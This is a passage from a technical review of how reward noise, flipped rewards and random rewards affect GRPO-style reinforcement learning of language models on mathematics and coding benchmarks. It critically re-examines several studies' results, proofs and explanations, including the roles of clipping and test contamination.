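| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Geometry3K | 40.43% | 43.10% | 44.67% |
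| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 73.62% | 74.04% | 76.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.05% | 82.12% | 84.92% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 53.68% | 59.14% | 62.07% |
| Ministral-8B, GSM8K | 82.34% | 83.70% | 87.23% |

Noise also helped three other training algorithms on GSM8K, by 1.56 to 1.82 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues report one result per setting, without repeated runs or error bars. Some of the gaps are small. The 1.69-point gap on GSM8K is 22 of the 1,319 test problems, and the 1.57-point gap on Geometry3K is nine of 601. The gap on MATH is about 227 of 5,003 problems, which is far too large for the choice of test questions to explain, though chance variation between training runs could still account for some of it.

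The best evidence for a real effect is that runs with either kind of noise finished ahead of runs without it in all ten combinations of model, dataset and algorithm. If noise made no difference, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about one in a thousand. A flaw common to all the runs could still produce this pattern, such as a learning rate that happened to suit the noisy runs better.

The headline claim is that noise makes training about ten times as fast, because the noisy runs after 1,000 steps roughly matched ordinary GRPO after 9,000. That ratio depends as much on how little the ordinary runs improved after step 1,000 as on the noise. On MATH, ordinary GRPO had reached 47.86% by step 1,000 and gained only 0.15 points in the next 8,000 steps, so any method slightly ahead at step 1,000 would have looked at least nine times as fast. The claim also fails for Mistral-7B, whose noisy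 runs reached at most 58.57% after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.14% for ordinary GRPO at the end.

### How much noise, and on what schedule?

Wei and colleagues varied the strength of the Gaussian noise on GSM8K. The first column gives its standard deviation as a share of the maximum reward:

| Strength of noise | Accuracy after 1,000 steps | Accuracy after 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.70% | 89.07% |
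| 0.6% | 85.97% | 89.54% |
| 1.2% | 86.40% | 90.14% |
| 2.9% | 89.02% | 90.46% |
| 5.8% | 87.64% | 90.07% |
| 17% | 87.87% | 89.46% |
| 29% | 86.81% | 88.95% |

Early results depend strongly on noise strength, with a sharp peak at 2.9%. By the end, all the noisy runs are within about 1.5 points of one another, and results with the strongest noise have fallen just below those with no noise. Uniform noise gives a similar pattern, with a larger drop at the strongest setting.

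Annealing theory predicts that noise should work best if it starts strong and fades. Wei and colleagues tried eight schedules, in four pairs that each included a reversed version. Seven of the eight finished below constant Gaussian noise, which reached 90.46%. Only a reversed cosine schedule did better, at 91.84%, while the ordinary cosine schedule reached 90.23%. They don't state which of the two lowers the noise, but the prediction gets little support either way, because at most one schedule that lowers the noise beat constant noise. The reversed cosine schedule's lead over constant noise is also only 18 test problems, and it's the best of eight attempts on the same test.

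### What the noise does to a group

Small noise affects GRPO's advantages very differently depending on whether the rewards in a group would otherwise be equal. For example, if four of eight responses are correct, the rewards without noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.029 shifts each advantage by about 0.029/0.5, or 0.06. One correct response might get an advantage of 1.05 and another 0.96, which leaves the update almost the same as it was without noise.

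If only one of the eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the typical shift rises to 0.09, but the correct response still has an advantage of about 2.65. In a mixed group, noise of this size can't change which responses training reinforces.

If all eight responses are correct, only the noise separates their rewards. GRPO divides that noise by its own standard deviation, so the advantages have a typical size of 1, as large as in a group with a real signal. For example, in a group of four, the size Wei and colleagues used, noise draws of 0.03, −0.01, −0.04 and 0.02 have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.027, which gives advantages of +1.10, −0.37, −1.46 and +0.73. Training then strongly encourages the first response and strongly discourages the third, although they are equally good.

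Shrinking the noise doesn't help. If every draw were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be ten times smaller too, and the advantages would be the same. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only if the noise is about as small as that constant.)

Uniform groups are common. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, about 66% of groups of four are uniform. If it has a 50% chance, 12.5% are. Both shares are higher if some problems are harder than others but the average success rate is the same. A large part of each noisy run on GSM8K may therefore have consisted of rewarding equally good responses at random.

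This explains one of the effects that Wei and colleagues emphasise. In ordinary GRPO, the size of the gradient often fell almost to zero, but with noise it did not. When all the responses in a group get the same reward, adding noise produces a gradient of normal size but random direction, so a normal-sized gradient does not show that the model is learning.

### Which explanation fits?

If noise helped by acting as heat, it should work on any kind of reward, because the random motion it adds depends on the strength of the noise and on the policy, not on whether the reward is pass-or-fail or continuous. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the pass-or-fail reward with scores between 0 and 1 from a reward model. GRPO finished at 88.21% without added noise, 88.12% with Gaussian noise and 88.63% with uniform noise. They conclude that noise helps only by smoothing discrete rewards, and the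 result counts against the heat explanation.

The full-size advantages in uniform groups don't change the conclusion of that comparison. With the reported learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and only one group of four per update, random advantages of size 1 imply a Langevin temperature of about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ for plain gradient steps with a Fisher information of 1. That is still thousands of times too low to cross a barrier of 0.1.

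Noise may instead help by producing random updates from uniform groups, for some reason unrelated to barriers. This fits the lack of any effect on continuous rewards, because scores from a reward model almost never agree exactly, which leaves hardly any uniform groups for noise to turn into updates. The explanation is also plausible for some models, since *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter article from Interconnects, describes a gain of 15.8 points on a mathematics test from purely random rewards. Because of such findings, Wei and colleagues included Llama and Mistral models, and noise helped those too.

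Two of their results fit this explanation badly. In uniform groups, GRPO scales weak noise up to the same strength as strong noise, so the weakest setting should have worked nearly as well as the best one. But after 1,000 steps it had gained 0.27 points over ordinary GRPO, while the best setting had gained 3.32. The other result comes from Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. In a uniform group, noise then gives advantages of only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in an evenly mixed group. The noise should have had a negligible effect in every group, yet accuracy rose from 86.13% to 87.69%. The gain is 21 test problems in one run, so it may be luck.

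DAPO, another variant, discards uniform groups and samples new ones. Noise raised its accuracy by 1.82 points, but this gain may not show whether noise helps once uniform groups are removed. Wei and colleagues put the noise inside the reward function, so DAPO's check for identical rewards probably ran on noisy rewards and found nothing to discard. Without noise, DAPO finished at 88.01%, no better than ordinary GRPO, which suggests that missing gradients were not what held the ordinary runs back.

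On GSM8K, noise might also help by masking trivial differences in reward. A correct answer earned 2 points, plus smaller scores for format, one of which subtracted 0.001 for every extra character after the end of the answer. Two correct responses could therefore differ by a few thousandths, and GRPO's normalization would make that difference count as much as a large one. Very strong noise would mask correctness as well. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for the Dr. GRPO result or the large gain on MATH, where the reward had fewer parts.

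None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Repeating the runs would be the most useful next step, because the results that conflict with the uniform-group explanation are among those that could most easily come from a single odd run.

### Does noise provably speed up training?

Wei and colleagues also present a proof that noise can shorten training. They take Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time, add the noise's variance $\sigma^2$ to the reward variance, get a bound of order

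$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \sigma^2\Big)^{-1/3}$$

and conclude that noise allows faster learning.

But the original bound assumes a fixed reward function, and fresh noise doesn't raise that function's variance. It also assumes exact gradients, which zero-mean noise doesn't change. Under those assumptions, training follows the same path and takes the same time with or without the noise.

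Adding $\sigma^2$ would make sense if every response kept the same noise value throughout training, because the noise would then be a persistent error. Even then, at the strength that worked best ($\sigma^2 = 0.0008$), the change in the bound would be far from a tenfold speed-up. The bound would fall by about 0.1% if the model solved every problem half the time, and by about 18% if it solved every problem once in a thousand attempts.

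The proposition also gives an upper bound on training time of order $1/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting probability of a sufficiently good response. The bound comes from Razin and colleagues' result that training is fast with some inaccurate reward models, which they proved by constructing a suitable reward model for the starting policy. Random noise also makes a reward less accurate, but it doesn't produce that particular model, so the bound doesn't apply.

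### Removing noise instead

Other recent methods treat similar noise as a fault. A language model that grades responses, for example from 1 to 10, may give the same response different grades. *ODRPO*, which proposes a training method for such grades, presents evidence that this noise can distort the statistics GRPO uses for normalisation and weaken the learning signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards flip and corrects the update accordingly, with consistent improvements in mathematics and programming.

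*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite of adding noise. Many popular reward models give different scores to responses of equal quality, so the paper proposes merging similar scores into clusters that each earn a single reward. This led to better policies but risks slower learning. With GRPO, merging would make rewards identical in some groups where they had differed only trivially, which is the reverse of what Wei and colleagues' noise does.

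The disagreement is partly about how strong the noise is. A grader whose marks vary by one point on a ten-point scale is about four times as noisy as Wei and colleagues' best setting, and much stronger noise gave smaller gains or none in their experiments. Reward models' errors also usually persist, unlike the noise that Wei and colleagues added.

### Has anyone shown an escape?

If adding noise only speeds up learning, the run without added noise should gradually catch up, but if noise frees the policy from a poor local optimum, the gap should persist or grow. On GSM8K, the run with Gaussian noise led by 3.32 points after 1,000 steps and by 1.39 after 9,000, which is consistent with faster learning. On MATH, its lead grew from 1.92 points to 4.54.

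The MATH result is the closest these language-model experiments come to an escape from a local optimum, but a plateau is a simpler explanation. Wei and colleagues report that gradients in the ordinary run nearly vanished after about step 2,000 because most responses in a batch earned the same reward. They didn't measure a barrier or check whether the noisy policy had found a different way of solving problems.

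A direct test would take a policy that has stalled and continue training from the same checkpoint several times with noise and several times without, tracking accuracy under the original reward. If accuracy in the noisy runs regularly fell before it rose, while the other runs stayed flat, the noise probably carried the policy over a barrier. If accuracy in the noisy runs rose steadily from the start, a barrier would be an unlikely explanation. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues ran such a test.

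## What do randomly flipped rewards do to training?

Randomly flipping rewards disturbs training far more than adding the small numbers that Wei and colleagues used. Flipping 40% of pass-or-fail rewards adds a variance of 0.24 to each reward, about 300 times the variance in their best setting. Several research groups have trained language models this way, mostly to learn how accurate a verifier has to be. Their experiments also test the annealing hypothesis, which holds that reward noise frees a policy from poor local optima. If it does, some noisy runs should end with higher scores than otherwise identical runs with clean rewards.

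### How much of the signal survives?

Suppose a verifier passes a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$ and fails a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever else is true of the response. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. With a perfect verifier the difference is 1, so $J$ is the share of the signal that survives. If $r$ is the true reward, the noisy reward is

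$$\tilde r = \rho^+ + J\,r + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with mean zero. The constant $\rho^+$ raises every response's reward equally and cancels, and $\varepsilon$ averages out. What remains is the clean policy gradient multiplied by $J$.

If 40% of rewards are flipped for both correct and wrong responses, correct responses earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so $J = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. When the policy produces one correct and one wrong response, the correct one scores higher 36% of the time, the wrong one scores higher 16% of the time, and otherwise they tie. A single comparison is weak evidence of which response is correct, but thousands of comparisons together still favor correct responses.

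GRPO loses more than this because it divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives the factor by which the average reward gradient shrinks as

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the noisy ones. On a problem the model solves half the time, 40% flips give $\alpha = 0.2$. On one it solves 5% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.22 and $\tilde\sigma$ is 0.49, so $\alpha$ is only 0.09. Flips therefore weaken the signal most on very hard and very easy problems.

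### Does noise change the destination or only the speed?

Rad and colleagues follow the probability $w$ that the policy answers a given problem wrongly. For GRPO with small steps and no KL penalty, they derive

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. One factor of $w(1-w)$ measures how strongly the policy's logit affects the expected reward. The other converts a change in the logit into a change in probability.

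The sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is positive, $w$ falls towards zero and the policy learns. If $J$ is zero, the average change is zero and the policy only drifts at random. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that training with a verifier slightly better than chance reaches the same result as training with a perfect one, but more slowly.

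The paper gives the ratio of the noisy speed to the clean speed as proportional to $1/J$, but its own equation makes that ratio proportional to $J$. The factor $1/J$ is roughly the ratio of the times needed, and the paper's example uses it that way, with training taking about twice as many steps at $J = 0.5$.

Even $1/J$ underestimates the slowdown once the policy is good. According to the equation, a policy trained with 40% of rewards flipped takes about six times as long as with clean rewards to go from 50% wrong to 10% wrong, and more than thirteen times as long to reach 1%. Clean rewards become nearly uniform as the policy improves, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation enlarges the few differences that remain. The division enlarges differences less when rewards are noisy, because the verifier keeps rejecting correct answers and the rewards never become uniform.

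To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, randomly flipping the unit test verdicts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no KL penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
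| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The order of the results fits the theory, and the change from learning to unlearning happens where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much faster than the equation suggests for such a small negative value. They point out that failing models may write longer responses, which earn zero reward when they exceed the length limit, and this could push the real $J$ lower.

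At $J = 0.3$, false negatives did less harm than false positives. The early stage of training explains this better than the late stage, which Rad and colleagues connect it with. When the model fails 87% of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 if the verifier rejects 70% of correct responses, but 0.44 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones, so their equation gives a speed 2.3 times higher in the first case. Passes are rare in that case and go only to correct responses, so GRPO gives those responses a large advantage. Late in training, the equation favours runs with false positives, because the error rate shrinks as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them.

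### Flipping whole groups or single responses

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noise comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on mathematics problems, with four responses per problem and no KL penalty. For a chosen share of problems, they flipped the rewards of all four responses. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of problems. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

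A drop of less than four points is surprisingly small for $J = 0.2$, but improving on this test may not require a very accurate reward. Lv and colleagues also tried ignoring the answer and rewarding any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "We know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the responses grew so long that the length limit cut them off. The model could therefore achieve most of the gain on MATH-500 without any information about correctness. The collapse at 50% flips shows that noise alone did not produce this gain.

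Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant, and its accuracy fell to zero when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped. As Gupta and Joshi point out, $J$ is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. PPO may also have contributed, because its baseline comes from a value network that cannot predict which questions will be flipped. If all four responses to a question are wrong, as often happens with a weak model, and the program flips their rewards, PPO strongly encourages all four. GRPO would make no update, because the four rewards would be equal.

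Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared ways of flipping directly. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 responses to each and redrawing the noise every time a problem came up. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. When the program flips a whole group, each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, the standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

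$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

so the signal shrinks by exactly $J$, without GRPO's extra loss. The table shows the average test reward on 90 validation problems over two fixed evaluations late in training:

| Groups flipped | Average reward | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.884 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.884 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.870 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.806 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 4 |

With up to 20% of rewards flipped, the average score drops by less than one point, although at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise never altered the penalty for leaving out a final block of code, so some of the improvement over the untrained model's score of 0.487 may come from learning to include one.

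Flipping single responses lowered the peak reward more than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the peak averaged 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 for clean rewards. Flipping the results of single tests gave 0.854. Plesner and colleagues did only two runs of each kind, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed a similar pattern. Lv and colleagues had expected the reverse and flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would slow convergence but barely affect the final result.

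Uniform groups probably account for much of the difference. Flipping a whole group's rewards leaves a uniform group uniform, whereas flipping 10% of rewards individually gives mixed rewards to 81% of uniform groups of 16, and GRPO then makes a full-size random update from each of these mixed groups. Such updates may explain the gains in Wei and colleagues' experiments, but they seem to have hurt here.

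The same error rate can do much more damage when the errors persist. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a small language model that predicted their results, and the reward peaked at only 0.704. The model correctly predicted a pass for more than 90% of the tests that the policy's programs passed, but it also predicted a pass for many that they failed.

### When does slower learning mean a lower score?

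Even if noise only slows training, it can appear to lower final accuracy, because most experiments stop after a fixed number of steps. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, in the time a clean run takes to go from 50% correct to 90%, a run with 40% of its rewards flipped reaches only 63%. Comparing them at that point would show a 27-point gap, although both runs are converging to the same accuracy.

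A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. It pulls the policy back towards the reference model with a force that noise does not weaken, so training settles where the weaker reward signal balances that pull. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that this point is always lower with noise. Its result amounts to

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}$$

where $s_0$ is the reference model's success rate, $s$ is the final one, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $s_0$ is 20% and $\beta$ is 1, the final success rate is 68% with clean rewards and 27% with 40% flips. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, both exceed 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore cannot explain a large loss by itself, at least in a model where success on each problem can change freely.

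The losses in that paper's own experiments were often large. They used Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and flipped the reward of each response independently:

| Model and test | Clean | $J = 0.7$ | $J = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33% | 69.40% | 62.21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69% | 59.84% | 50.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93% | 39.70% | 34.24% |
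| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76% | 51.01% | 52.56% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24% | 39.49% | 24.87% |

Losses in the full set ranged from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B at $J = 0.3$, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at $J = 0.1$. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the damage to training for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

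The harm from mild noise can also go undetected in a short run. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K with GRPO for 80 steps. Clean rewards raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%. With 30% flipped, two runs had achieved 61% and 83% of the clean run's gain on separate validation problems by step 60.

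Hou argues that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the shrinking of the signal, because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. That would hold if flips multiplied every reward in a group by the same constant, but they shrink the signal only on average, and Plesner and colleagues stress that GRPO normalises each set of noisy rewards as it occurs. With 10% flips and a 20% success rate, the average gradient therefore falls to 73% of its clean size. The Adam optimiser can restore the step size only where signal dominates noise in the gradient. A simpler explanation is that the clean run was already close to its plateau at step 80, so a somewhat slower noisy run could nearly catch up.

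Hou's other experiment shows how much training benefits from averaging over many verdicts. It used the same verifiers to pick the best of 32 responses from the untrained model. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, but accuracy reached only 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 28.7% with 30% flipped. One false positive can decide which response is picked, whereas 80 steps of training combine about 20,000 verdicts.

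### Can a correction undo the flips?

If the error rates are known, a simple correction makes the noisy reward equal the true reward on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* replaces a pass with $(1-\rho^+)/J$ and a fail with $-\rho^+/J$, where $\rho^+$ is the probability that a wrong response passes, $\rho^-$ is the probability that a correct one fails, and $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. If 40% of rewards are flipped at random, a pass becomes 3 and a fail becomes −2. A correct response then averages $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$.

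The correction restores the size of the signal but also increases the noise. In this example, the corrected reward for any one response has a standard deviation of about 2.4. The correction does not reveal which verdicts are wrong or change which responses in a group have positive advantages. In Dr. GRPO it multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which matters mainly when there is a KL penalty, because the reward regains its strength relative to the penalty.

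Standard GRPO undoes the correction by dividing by the standard deviation. The paper therefore subtracts the variance that the flips contribute and divides by the resulting estimate of the standard deviation without flips. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, this raised accuracy from 75.73% to 77.88%, close to the clean run's 78.38%.

With Dr. GRPO, the correction improved all 16 combinations of model, test and error rate. It also helped with real reward models whose error rates were unknown. The researchers estimated these rates by setting aside a fifth of the training problems, altering half the correct answers to make wrong ones, and counting the reward model's mistakes. One reward model rejected 39% of correct answers, and correcting for this raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.52% to 59.21% on GSM8K. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5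 points and 0.1 points. The method assumes that errors are random, and a reward model may make different mistakes on altered answers than on the policy's own.

### Did any noisy run beat its clean counterpart?

A few noisy results were higher than the clean ones, but none clearly shows an escape from a local optimum.

| Study | Runs per setting | Noisy results above clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | 5 | None |
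| Lv and colleagues | No repeats reported | 20% flips, on two of three tests |
| Plesner and colleagues | 1 to 6 | pass@1 and pass@16 at several noise levels, by more than the variation between runs |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | One result reported | None without the correction; four with it |
| Hou | 2 | One of two runs with 10% flips, by less than the difference between those runs |

Lv and colleagues attribute their exceptions to fluctuation on two difficult tests, and without repeated runs there is no way to check.

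Only Plesner and colleagues' result exceeds a measured variation between runs. With 10% of groups flipped, the share of problems solved at the first attempt (pass@1) peaked at 84.1%, compared with 81.4% for clean rewards. Two runs at each setting differed from each other by less than a point. But the gap is between two and three of the 90 validation problems, and the scores are the best that each run reached at any checkpoint. Many of the later noisy runs had twice as many evaluations as the clean ones, giving them more chances of a lucky peak. Six runs at the same noise level had a slightly lower peak test reward than the clean runs. Plesner and colleagues do not claim that the noise helped.

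Their figures for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct, are more suggestive. Clean training peaked at 89.4%, while runs with 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of groups flipped peaked between 91.5% and 93.3%. The noisy runs may have escaped a local optimum, but noise also slows the process by which one correct method crowds out the others, so a noisy run may keep more variety at the same training step.

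The corrected runs of Llama-3.2-1B finished up to 5.4 points above the clean run. This looks like the benefit expected from annealing, since the corrected reward equals the true reward plus zero-mean noise. But all three large gains are measured against the same clean result of 65.69%, so one unlucky clean run would also explain them. Another comparison in the paper suggests how much results can vary by chance. Applying the correction to standard GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation leaves every advantage essentially unchanged, yet with one reward model, accuracy was 72.82% with the correction and 76.47% without it. Unless the runs differed in some other way, this 3.7-point difference is due to chance.

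Plesner and colleagues show reward noise helping a search leave a poor region, but in a problem with only two parameters. They used the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many local optima around one global optimum. Without noise, searches from three starting points all stayed near where they began. With random numbers added to the reward, some moved towards the global optimum. Their policy sampled points with a fixed spread, so the noise kept its strength throughout, whereas in a language model it fades as the policy becomes certain.

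## Why did some models improve under random rewards?

When a coin flip decides every reward, $J = 0$ and the average policy gradient is zero. In the experiments that flipped half of all rewards, accuracy fell or barely changed. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. This is the strongest apparent case of reward noise helping a language model, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

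### Which rewards worked, and for which models?

Shao and colleagues used GRPO with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. They compared several rules for giving a reward, starting each time from the same model, which scored 49.4%:

| A response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
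| it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| it puts something in the answer box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards led to gains of 15 to 20 points whether the probability of reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups contain any reward, so nearly every group has identical rewards and no effect on training.

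Among other model families, the OLMo models performed about the same after training with rewards unrelated to correctness, and the Llama models mostly performed the same or worse.

### Does clipping strengthen existing habits?

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes random rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of responses. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping removes gradients that would move it further but keeps those that would move it back. With random rewards, the two are equally strong on average before clipping, so the remaining gradients move the probability back towards its old value.

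A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and clipping pulls it back when it passes either one. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls it down but still pulls it up whenever it falls below 0.68. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often worked through problems in Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to generate the output itself. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. These were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code 98% of the time but was more accurate without it.

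Shao and colleagues also compared how the model answered each of the 500 problems before training and after 150 steps of random rewards. Their percentages work out to these numbers:

| Before → after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → prose | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Prose → prose | 33 | 15 | 31 |

Most of the net gain of 78 problems came from those where the model switched from prose to code. Where it used code both before and after training, it did slightly worse after training. Training had made the model use code more often without making it better at using it. A prompt that made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4%, almost the same as the 65.0% it reached after 150 steps of random rewards.

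The evidence that clipping caused this switch is weaker. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain when they prevented clipping. But two of their three ways of preventing it allowed only one update per batch instead of eight, so the model also had less training. In the third, they turned clipping off, and the results varied widely, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attributed the effect to the training algorithm in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025). Under random rewards, two algorithms that neither clip nor divide by the standard deviation left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a simple choice between two equally good actions, GRPO tended to favour the one that was more likely at the start, but the plain policy gradient did not.

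Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their repeated runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, so accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell.

They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that its contribution to an update is at least 17 times smaller than the rest. This doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because the rest averages out to zero over many updates, and the accumulated effect of a steady bias 17 times smaller would match it after about 300 updates. The gains without clipping are better evidence, since they mean that clipping isn't necessary for improvement.

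It is unclear why the two groups got different results. Chen and colleagues say that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the system prompt that Shao and colleagues describe includes it. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the explanation.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH-500 before fine-tuning. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them generate the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it completed none of the problems exactly and answered only 2% correctly.

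The model had clearly seen much of the test, but memory might not explain the gain. To find out whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps each. Exact answers were too rare to reward, so the team gave partial credit for answers close to the true value. With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily improved until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it made small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step ones.

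Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But their math problems are long calculations with awkward decimals, which the model found difficult. If random rewards help only when a model is already good at a task, they would fail on these problems too.

Comparing results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, keeps the type of problem the same. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but such gains largely disappeared on the 2025 problems, which were published after the model's release. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text, it could fill in the rest for 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. This supports contamination, although each year has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is about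 three problems.

However, memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem changed, but stopped using code when the story in the problem changed. The model may have memorised ways of solving familiar-looking problems as well as particular answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network. During training on wrong answers, the model assigned more probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but less to the text as a whole. Llama did not show this pattern. The researchers traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by rescaling particular neurons.

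Yan and colleagues partly assume their conclusion, because they counted a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include a problem the model solved by switching to code. On LiveMathBench, where memory could not help, accuracy still rose slightly, and the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that better formatting and existing abilities explain this smaller gain.

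### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. One of their examples is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when the gradients exploded around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

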